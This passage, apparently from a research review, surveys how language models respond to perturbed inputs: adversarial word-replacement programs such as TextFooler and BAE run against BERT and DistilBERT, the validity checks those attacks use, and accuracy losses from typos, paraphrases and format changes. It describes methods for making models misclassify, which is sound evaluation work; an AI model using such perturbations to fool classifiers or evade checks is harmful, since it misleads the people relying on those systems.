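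Other programs take candidate replacements from a language model or from a map of related words. Chiang and Lee looked at the top 30 candidates for each replaced word under three methods. On average, the list included 0.22 synonyms with the right sense under the best method and 0.08 under the worst. More than 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word, although nobody checked by hand how many of these would have been acceptable in context.

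Grammar checkers are a weak filter too. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which the checker LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence.

### Similarity thresholds

Many programs also use a numerical test of meaning. An encoder turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program accepts a replacement only if the similarity between the old and new embeddings is above a threshold. A similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The threshold is hard to choose, and similarity may not track meaning at all.

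Morris and colleagues tested the thresholds in TextFooler and in an earlier program, GeneticAttack. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4, "agree", as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The wording of the survey may explain part of the contrast, since people can call two sentences "similar" just because few words differ.

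The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results for BERT on three collections of reviews. The success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which TextFooler found a change that made BERT misclassify them.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original thresholds | Meaning rating, stricter thresholds | Success rate, original (%) | Success rate, stricter (%) |
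|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

Most of the fall came from the word threshold. Removing it brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset, while removing the grammar checker changed the rate by less than 2 points.

BERT was evidently much less fragile than the original figures suggested, at least under changes that people accept as keeping the meaning. But the fall in successful attacks doesn't measure how many of the earlier ones were invalid, because a stricter threshold rejects good replacements along with bad ones and leaves the program fewer to try. Some of the remaining failures look like real mistakes by BERT. For example, its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped when "film" became "films".

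That example is typical of what strict thresholds let through. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms, because the researchers who built these embeddings had pushed antonyms apart. It scored only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms and 0.433 against other forms of the same word, so "recommends" tends to be rated closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of tense and number over synonyms, and LanguageTool tends to miss the errors those changes cause.

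Sentence similarity is no better at detecting a changed meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item with random common words, the similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, and many programs accept 0.85 or less. Replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The encoder gives similar embeddings to texts that share most of their words, even when the other words change the meaning.

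### Language models as judges

More recent studies often ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B to judge 313 pairs made with the perturbations in his catalogue. It judged every pair with changed formatting or padding to have the same meaning, but only 74% of those with word-level changes. The share judged to have the same meaning averaged 67% for changes meant to preserve meaning and 15% for changes that deliberately altered the content, so the model could partly distinguish the two.

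It also made at least one clear mistake, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly have the same answer. All 313 pairs came from six original texts, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to each kind of change.

The scoring scale can hide problems too. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests models that call software tools, used GPT-5.4 to rate 196 altered texts from 1 to 5 and reported the share that scored 1 or 2, meaning that the intent had shifted or broken. No reworded description of a tool's parameters scored that low, yet the paper mentions "standard deviation" becoming "variance measure", which is a different quantity (the square of the standard deviation). The reported share also excludes scores of 3, which mean that a parameter has become ambiguous, although this ambiguity can easily change which tool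 call is correct.

### Human checks of machine-written paraphrases

Researchers usually judge automatic checks by comparing them with human judgments, but people can't read every changed question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase each of 53,966 benchmark questions five times, which comes to about 270,000 texts. Most researchers who use human checkers give them a small sample.

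Samples checked by hand show that the quality of paraphrases depends heavily on which model writes them. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, uses three models to rewrite stilted template questions as a scientist might ask them, and reports a manual check of 50 rewrites from each.

| Model writing the paraphrase | Same meaning (%) | Unambiguous (%) | Fluent (%) |
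|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78 | 80 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 68 | 96 |

Nearly all the rewrites were fluent, so checking fluency alone would not have revealed that more than a third of Gemma's had changed the question. The largest of the three models was the least faithful. But the sample was only fifty items, so even GPT-OSS's 96% is compatible with a true rate of about 87%.

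The verdict also depends on how strict the checker is. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) audited 50 supposedly harmless paraphrases of models' explanations and found 72% valid by a strict standard and 86% by a lenient one. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) includes a case where a checker could reasonably hesitate. The question asked which two terms describe weather, and a model reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the annotators objected that the question asks for two terms and the new option no longer gives any.

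A paraphrase can also keep a question's meaning and still spoil a test if it repeats another paraphrase. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 paraphrases, two for each of 200 questions. For 138 questions (69%), the two paraphrases were the same. A researcher who counted them as different versions of the question would find perfect agreement between them and overestimate the model's stability. Another six of the 400 paraphrases (1.5%) stopped in the middle of a sentence.

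### Edits that people really made

Programs or models made all the changes to the texts in these audits. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, instead took their changes from Wikipedia's revision histories. They used nine reading-comprehension datasets whose passages come from Wikipedia. For each passage, they looked for an edit and replaced the earlier version with the later one, keeping the questions and reference answers the same. The edits included grammar corrections, added facts and vandalism.

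This settles whether the changes are natural, but a natural change can still alter the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore kept a passage only if, for at least one of its questions, every reference answer still appeared somewhere in the new version.

On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about passages, real edits had very little effect. Sixteen models from the BERT generation all lost accuracy, but none lost more than 1.52% of its score overall. The larger models that Wu and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, ranged from a slight gain to a loss of 1.37%, except for Falcon-7B, which lost 5.38% on one version of the dataset.

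Wu and colleagues report considerably larger losses on two "challenge" sets, where validity matters more. They built these sets from questions that the older models had answered correctly on one version of a passage and incorrectly on the other. They also chose which version to call the original according to which order produced more failures. On the first set, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.2% on the original passages and 85.9% on the edited ones. GPT-4o played no part in choosing the questions, so its loss suggests that the same edits cause errors in different models. However, if an edit removes the information needed for an answer, almost every model will fail, so selecting questions by failure also selects invalid ones.

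In a human check, two people answered questions about 210 edited passages on which at least one older model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and a third person settled their disagreements. They could still find the reference answer in 86% of cases. In the other 14%, about 30 cases, the model's change of answer may not have been a mistake. If a similar share of questions in the first challenge set were invalid, that would be enough to account for GPT-4o's entire 7-point loss.

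Wu and colleagues report this check only for SQuAD, but the largest average loss, 22%, was on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic. Individual models lost between 8% and 43% there. An answer such as "3" might well still appear in a passage after an editor has changed the figures it was calculated from. Without a human check, it's hard to say how much of the loss on DROP reflects poor reasoning.

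The location of an edit mattered more than its type. Copy-editing, elaboration and vandalism were about as common in the cases that caused failures as in those that did not. But editors had left the sentence containing the answer untouched in 71.5% of the cases that did not cause failures and only 34.5% of those that did. Edits to that sentence are also the most likely to change the correct answer.

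Some of the failures were clearly the models' errors. One passage listed notable graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more names, including a former chief operating officer of the same bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B switched their answer from Corzine to the former chief operating officer. The edited passage still supports the original answer, so a careful reader would answer Corzine.

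Revision histories are a limited source of tests because they supply changes to passages, not to the questions users type, and the method works only for datasets built from Wikipedia. The models' training data may also include one version of a passage.

### When readers err too

The most direct check is to give the altered text to people and ask them to do the model's task. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did this with 378 participants. They ran nine word-replacement programs against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three collections of reviews. Each participant labelled the sentiment of a mix of five altered and five original texts, and never saw both versions of the same text in this part of the survey.

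Participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28.14% of the altered texts, which is the paper's headline figure, and on 11.22% of the originals, so the alterations account for a difference of about 17 percentage points. They identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, so a large share also failed the standard of naturalness.

The differences between programs are large.

| Program | Altered texts that readers labelled correctly (%) |
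|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 |
| CLARE | 55.4 |
| PSO | 63.5 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 |
| PWWS | 74.8 |
| FGA | 84.2 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 |
| IGA | 87.5 |
| *Original texts* | *88.8* |

Readers did little better than chance on texts changed by BAE and CLARE. Both programs use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, but a word can fit and still reverse the meaning. For example, "good" and "awful" both fit in "The food was …". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had already reported that most such programs produce unnatural text and often fail to preserve the label.

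Whether TextFooler's successes count as valid depends on whether a change must preserve the text's meaning or only its correct answer. People who rated the changes for Morris and colleagues were on average unsure whether the meaning had survived, so many of the successes are invalid by the first standard. But readers labelled the changed texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant, so most of the successes are real errors by the model if only the answer must stay the same. PWWS falls in between, since most of its replacements came from the wrong sense of a word, but readers still labelled three quarters of its texts correctly.

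DistilBERT had misclassified every one of these altered texts, and comparing it with human readers shows which of those failures count against the model. If readers agree on a new answer, the change has probably altered the correct one, and a model that gives the new answer is right. If readers disagree with each other, the text may no longer contain enough information for anyone to decide, and the model's error is little evidence of how it handles irrelevant differences. If readers remain as accurate as before and the model doesn't, the model is responding to something it should ignore.

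Readers also make mistakes through haste or limited skill, and those mistakes don't invalidate a question. Of the 378 participants, 59 had only limited working proficiency in English. A study therefore needs to measure readers' accuracy on the original texts as well as the altered ones. People often make mistakes in long calculations even though the answer is definite, so for these it makes more sense to work out the answer to the changed question independently than to rely on readers' answers.

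The 11.22% of originals on which readers disagreed with the dataset may also include some whose labels were wrong from the start. A wrong label distorts some measures but not others. If a model answers both the original and the changed question correctly, both answers are scored as wrong, so the model's robust correctness falls but its consistency doesn't. If the model answers the original correctly and then switches to the wrongly labelled answer on the changed question, the switch is scored as an improvement.

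## Do typos and other noise change a model's answers?

Typos have lowered the accuracy of every generation of language models that researchers have tested, including GPT-5.4 from 2026. The loss depends on how many words contain errors and whether the rest of the text still shows what the writer meant. Noise is any error that the writer, or software between the writer and the model, introduces by accident. A reader can usually work out the intended text, so researchers assume that noise doesn't change the correct answer.

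| Kind of noise | Intended text | Text with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | question | quesiton |
| Dropped letter | question | quetion |
| Neighbouring key | question | quesrion |
| Scrambled interior | question | qseuoitn |
| Fully scrambled word | question | tqiuonse |
| Wrong spacing | question | quest ion |
| Speech-recognition error | which one | witch one |
| Scanning error | modern | modem |
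| Input-method error (Japanese) | machine learning | learning opportunities |

The last example comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026). Many people write Japanese by typing the sound of a word in Roman letters, which a program called an input method converts into Japanese characters. "Machine learning" and "learning opportunities" sound the same in Japanese, so the program may choose the wrong one.

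### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

A model receives tokens, not letters. To choose the tokens, developers commonly use a program that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one token, and rarer words as a few familiar parts. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, give the example of "playing", which BERT's tokenizer can split into "play" and "ing". A typo disrupts this as follows:

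1. If someone types "plyaing", the tokenizer no longer finds "play". It has to cover the letters with other pieces from its vocabulary, perhaps "ply", "ai" and "ng".
2. The model looks up the embedding of each piece. It learned these embeddings from the texts in which the pieces occurred, so the one for "ply" may have more to do with plywood than with playing.
3. The model then has to work out from these pieces and the surrounding words that the writer meant "playing". This is easier if its training data contained similar misspellings.

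*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how typos affect a whole arithmetic question. Typos in about a tenth of the words increased its length from 48 to 63 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 14 without the typos, but with them it answered 4, a number it had copied from the question.

### From broken translations to GPT-4

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested systems that translated French, German and Czech into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Nematus, a system that read pieces of words, scored 34.2 on clean German. Its score fell to 3.4 when every word of four or more letters had two neighbouring letters swapped, and to 0.6 when every word had one letter replaced with the letter on a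 neighbouring key.

Few people type that badly, so Belinkov and Bisk also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and the writing of language learners. They could replace about 40% of the German words with such mistakes, and Nematus scored 10.7 on the resulting text. Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the same kind of text, and rose only to 25.0 when Google's spell-checker corrected the text first.

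They also built a system that represented each word by the average of its letters. Scrambling a word could not affect this system, because the average is the same in any order. It scored 34.3 on scrambled French but only 4.3 on French with keyboard errors, so making it immune to one kind of noise gave it almost no protection against another.

Moradi and Samwald found smaller but substantial losses in pretrained models, partly because their noise was much lighter. When they inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated a letter in questions that BERT had to classify by type, its score fell from 90.4 to between 76 and 79. ELMo, an older model that builds its words from characters, started lower, at 84.8, but lost less under all five changes. With inserted letters, it outscored BERT 80.4 to 77.4.

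GPT-4 could handle much heavier noise. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in 418 sentences from recent news and asked models to restore the originals. They measured errors by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 removed at least 95% of the distance between the scrambled and original sentences. Other models did reasonably well when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse when those letters were scrambled too.

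GPT-4 could also reason from scrambled text. With clean worked examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 66.9% of a set of algebra word problems in their original form and 64.2% when they were fully scrambled. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. But Cao and colleagues left the numerals intact, so the models had to recover only the words.

### Why a scrambled word is often recoverable

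Sperduti and Moreo examined how much information scrambling destroys. They counted how many of the 1,094,782 different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, become indistinguishable from another word if the order of the inner letters is lost, as "form" and "from" do. Only 1,372 did, or about 0.12%. When the position of every letter was lost, so that "listen" and "silent" also looked the same, the number rose to 13,904, or 1.27%.

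Some of these words are very common, so their small share of the vocabulary understates how often they appear in text. Sperduti and Moreo therefore removed each ambiguous word from its sentence and checked which candidate BERT assigned the highest probability. This was the right word in 96.6% of 2.55 million sentences when only the order of the inner letters was lost, and in 97.0% of 36.2 million when the order of all the letters was lost. Always choosing the more common word would also be right much of the time, since "from", for example, is far more frequent than "form". The rest of each sentence was free of errors, so the task was easier than reading a message full of them.

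Typos are harder to correct in numbers than in words. "Qusetion" almost certainly means "question", but if someone types 61 instead of 16, both are valid numbers and the sentence may make sense with either.

### Typos compared with harmless filler

Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (practical physical knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They used 1,000 questions per task and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They added typos to 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, either by replacing one letter with the character on a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text but leave its words intact.

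The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the four models, with changes at the 10% level.

| Task | Clean (%) | Neighbouring keys (%) | Swapped letters (%) | Filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.8 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| PIQA | 89.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 88.4 |
| HellaSwag | 86.3 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |

The other models showed the same contrast, and the gap widened as the changes became more frequent. At the 30% level, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K was 19.1% with neighbouring keys and 16.3% with swapped letters, but 84.0% with filler. On PIQA, where guessing between two options gives 50%, it scored 49.4% with neighbouring keys and 54.1% with swapped letters.

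The filler results therefore show that extra length alone doesn't cause such losses. Zhu and colleagues ran a more exact control, but its results were less conclusive. They padded GSM8K questions with neutral words until the questions had as many tokens as ones with typos. On 500 questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters, so one kind of typo did less harm than the padding. Better evidence comes from 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. The more a typo broke up the tokens, the more likely the model was to get the altered question wrong, even after Zhu and colleagues allowed for the added length.

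The size of the effect is also uncertain. Three experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with neighbouring-key errors at the 10% level, and its accuracy fell by 18, 5 and 38 percentage points. The experiments used 1,000, 500 and 100 questions respectively, but the large spread in results suggests that they also differed in their prompts or in some other way.

### Whether misplaced attention causes the errors

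Zhu and colleagues explain the losses partly by attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens in a language model. At each layer, the model updates its representation of a token using a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it, with weights that add up to one. The researchers measured how much of this weight went to tokens damaged by typos, an effect they call attention diversion. With swapped letters in 30% of the words, the damaged tokens received from 17% of the weight in Llama 3.1 8B to 53% in Qwen3.5-9B, often more than their share of the text. With filler, the figure stayed below 2.5%.

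A high share doesn't prove that the attention is harmful, since a model may need to attend closely to a damaged word to identify it. Reducing the attention that Llama 3.1 8B paid to tokens with unusual internal representations lowered its accuracy further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. The amount of diverted attention also doesn't explain which tasks lose the most accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but its accuracy fell several times as much on GSM8K.

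In another experiment, they ran each model on clean and damaged versions of 100 GSM8K questions, then copied parts of the computation from the clean run into the damaged run. Copying only the attention weights made three of the four models significantly worse, while copying only the embeddings significantly helped one model. Copying both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Qwen3.5-9B, which had lost less accuracy, showed no reliable gain.

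Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention helps only if the tokens it points to still carry the right content. The result fits that explanation, but transferring both parts is also close to giving the model the clean question, so a large recovery would be expected under many other explanations.

Breaking up tokens does not always cause many errors, either. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K questions with simulated scanning errors, which broke up the tokens more than typos did. At the 20% level, the model scored 93%, compared with 95% on clean questions. Swapping letters at the 10% level broke up the tokens far less but reduced accuracy to 79%. The researchers suggest that swaps did more harm because they produce fragments the model has rarely seen, whereas scanning errors produce familiar ones.

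### When a typo changes a number

Some of the losses on GSM8K may come from altered numbers, because the typos Zhu and colleagues added could change numbers as well as words. In 237 GSM8K cases that models had answered correctly without typos, swapping letters or digits led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when it changed a numeral and 33% of the time when it didn't.

The researchers describe a damaged numeral as information the model can't recover from the rest of the question. But if a typo turns 16 apples into 61, the correct answer has probably changed too, so the question is no longer a valid invariance test. The models still failed 33% of the remaining cases, which is high for questions they could answer without the noise.

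Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by not adding typos to numbers, whether written as digits or words. They also tried to imitate real typing. Their program uses the keyboard layout of each language, swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, and makes more errors in long words and towards the ends of words. On average, people judged 10.0 out of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 when a simpler program made the errors.

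On translated school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested fell from about 40% to about 27% when 70% of the words had typos. Qwen3.5-9B lost far more accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where only 30% of the words had typos. Protecting numbers from typos is probably an important reason for the difference, but it can't be the only one because the models and questions also differ.

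Zhao and colleagues also compared their typos with those of the simpler program on Gemma 3 4B. With typos in 70% of the words, the model's accuracy in mathematics was 38.8% with their program and 12.0% with the simpler one. In reading comprehension, the difference was only about 6 points. The researchers suggest that realistic typos are easier for the model because similar ones occur in its training data. The gap might also be much larger in mathematics because the simpler program altered some numbers.

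### Larger models and GPT-5.4

Larger models are somewhat less sensitive to typos. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. When 10% of the words had typos, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest OLMo model lost 9.5% and the largest 4.3%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

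The far larger Llama 3.3 70B lost only one point each on BoolQ and GSM8K when Zhu and colleagues put neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words. Swapped letters lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points but had little effect on BoolQ. On harder algebra problems, its score fell from 68% to 62% with neighbouring-key errors and to 60% with swaps. Filler, which had barely affected the smaller models, lowered it to 64%. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

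Zhu and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". In this table, too, 10% of the words have typos.

| Task | None: clean (%) | None: keys (%) | None: swaps (%) | High: clean (%) | High: keys (%) | High: swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
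| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| *Average* | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points from neighbouring-key typos when it reasoned first and 9.3 when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because the model carries an early misreading through more steps.

The evidence for this is weak. Each task had only 100 questions, and the difference between the two losses is about 22 answers out of 400. If the four accuracies came from independent samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points, more than the 5.4-point difference. A paired analysis might narrow the margin, but Zhu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

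The result also depends heavily on HellaSwag, where reasoning increased the loss by 17 answers. Reasoning increased the loss by 8 on BoolQ and reduced it by 8 on PIQA. The researchers explain how they extracted answers for GSM8K but not for the other tasks. HellaSwag is multiple choice, so a difference in how the model phrased its choice could have affected the scores. On GSM8K, some swaps may have changed the correct answer.

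When the older GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K questions without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 42% to 50% after the researchers added neighbouring-key errors. Typos are unlikely to make arithmetic easier, so the rise is probably due to the small sample of 100 questions. The results show that GPT-5.4 still makes more mistakes when some words contain typos, but they don't show whether reasoning helps or hurts.

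### Other languages and ways of typing

Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of typos varied widely between languages. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models lost 17.5% of their average score in Bengali, 10.0% in Hindi, 5.6% in English and 4.0% in German. The Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian but gained 2.0% in English. Models have usually seen much more text in English than in Bengali, including more misspelt text. The Russian result shows that the amount of text isn't the only factor, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the Latin script also matters.

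The effect of typos also depended on the task. When 10% of the words had typos, the Qwen models' scores barely changed on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell about five points on reading comprehension. Typos in the source text also did less harm when a model translated out of English, the language the models read best, than when it translated into English.

One wrong keystroke can garble text much more in Japanese than in English, because the input method converts the mistake along with the rest of the word. For example, someone who means to type *sanka* ("participation") but types *sanak* may get two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k". Mibayashi and Ohshima simulated five kinds of error in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

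| Error | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9 |
| Keys in the wrong order | 56.2 |
| Wrong key | 54.2 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9 |
| Wide letters and digits instead of normal ones | 61.0 |

All 11 models lost accuracy when keys were wrong or in the wrong order. The other three kinds of error had little effect on average, although some of them look severe. In one question, the input method turned "As of 2024, currently" into "2024, original sin", because the two Japanese words sound alike, and the model still chose the right Nintendo console. The rest of the question made the meaning clear. The last two kinds of error can only affect questions that contain Roman letters or digits, so they are a milder test.

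Zhu and colleagues found that "keyboard" errors reduced performance on Chinese mathematics from 94% to 64%. They made these errors by replacing a Chinese character with one that has a nearby number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. People usually type Chinese by sound, so real slips would produce different errors.

### Questions from people without lawyers

Benchmark questions are usually well written, but the people who might benefit most from a model don't always write that way. Lou and Shin (2026) make this point about legal advice in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. About three quarters of the roughly twenty million cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer, but legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already organized.

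Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. They tested three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. All three generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed, though more typos did not always mean more errors. With only 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and the researchers present the experiment as a first demonstration.

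In one of their examples, a typo changes the content of a legal question. Swapping two letters turned "on demand of Katrina" into "no demand of Katrina". A careful reader can probably see what happened, but a spell-checker wouldn't flag it, because "no" is also a word.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatment choices of models and clinicians when a patient's stated gender, or the style or format of the patient's description, changes. According to the paper, some rewrites may hide or play down clinical information. A changed recommendation may then be reasonable, and the clinicians' choices help show whether it is.

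### Recovering the text and reasoning from it

To answer a question with typos, a model has to work out what the writer meant and then find the answer. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. The error could also come later, as when a model in Brittlebench copied broken spacing into a program that may otherwise have been correct.

Cao and colleagues asked models both to restore scrambled passages and to answer questions about them. For the questions, they compared accuracy with a clean passage, a scrambled passage and a passage whose letters they had replaced at random. With the scrambled passage, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the accuracy it gained from reading the clean passage instead of the random one. It restored the same kind of text almost perfectly, so it may sometimes have been able to recover the words but failed to use them when answering. The researchers did not match restorations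 with answers for each question, so they could not confirm this.

A second approach is to repair the text before the model answers. Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite questions containing typos before a smaller model answered them. On BoolQ questions with neighbouring-key errors, accuracy rose from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean questions. This suggests that the smaller model's difficulty was in working out what the misspelled text said. Rewriting made no difference on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, since a rewriter can't restore a number if nothing in the text shows what it was. Accuracy there stayed at 48% and 49% for the two kinds of typo, compared with 69% on clean questions.

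Correcting noisy text can also introduce errors. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected BoolQ questions itself, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the answer depended on.

Zhu and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems, then swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equally long part of the problem that mattered. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the part that mattered. When they were in the irrelevant sentence, it fell by 2.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that models fail mainly because they lose information they need. If broken tokens disrupted the model's reasoning in general, swaps in the irrelevant sentence should also have done considerable harm. However, damage to numbers may account for part of the 21-point drop.

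The researchers' most direct repair, replacing the damaged tokens with the original ones, fully restored accuracy. This repair gives the model the clean question again, which it was already known to answer at that rate. The result therefore can't show how well the model reasons while reading damaged text, though the researchers take it as proof that the model's reasoning is intact.

A stronger test would ask the model to restore the text and to answer the same question, in separate conversations, and repeat both several times. If the model can't restore the text, its wrong answer is weak evidence about its reasoning. If it restores the text correctly and can answer the restored version, but still fails on the version with typos, it has the necessary abilities but doesn't combine them reliably. The test should also include the clean question, because typos can't lower accuracy much on questions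 the model already gets wrong. For example, *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos became more frequent, but found no clear trend on the much harder GPQA.

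## Do rewording and reformatting change a model's answers?

Rewording or reformatting a question changes some of a model's answers. Early studies probably overstated how many, because their scoring rules could mark a right answer as wrong. The table shows a multiple-choice question and five ways to change it without changing the correct answer.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| *None* | Choose the correct answer. Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis? A. Oxygen B. Carbon dioxide C. Nitrogen |
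| Vocabulary | Which gas do plants **absorb** during photosynthesis? |
| Syntax | **During photosynthesis**, which gas do plants take in? |
| Instructions | **Pick the option that best answers the question.** |
| Layout | QUESTION:: which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis? (1) Oxygen (2) Carbon dioxide (3) Nitrogen |
| Option order | A. Carbon dioxide B. Nitrogen C. Oxygen |

Reordering the options moves the correct letter from B to A, but the correct answer is still carbon dioxide.

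### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing a prompt's formatting but not its wording in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules that generate formats a person might plausibly choose, varying the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering of options. They applied these formats to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, which is a model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst.

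With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The spread reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B on one task. In another example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among that task's four labels would give about 25%, so the 4.3% score suggests that the colons pushed the model towards a label that was usually wrong.

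The spread is the difference between a model's best and worst scores across formats, so it depends on how many formats a researcher tries. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, and its largest spread was 56 points.

No format was best for every model. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would trail by at least two points in another. A researcher who tests every model in the same format may therefore favour one by accident.

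### Instructions

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested models on reworded task instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases, and a person discarded the 10% to 16% that were incorrect. The tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and from two subsets of the larger benchmark BIG-bench.

Falcon-7B succeeded 81% of the time when asked to write a word that does not "contain" a given letter, but only 19% of the time when the instruction said "have" instead of "contain". This pair is an extreme case that the researchers picked from a large collection. The accuracies they list for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so each is probably based on only 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet.

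Model rankings changed as well. On one BIG-bench task, T0pp came first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. Rankings agreed only weakly across instructions on all ten LMENTRY tasks. They agreed considerably more on the harder BIG-bench tasks, where every instruction included an example of the expected answer format.

### The order of the options

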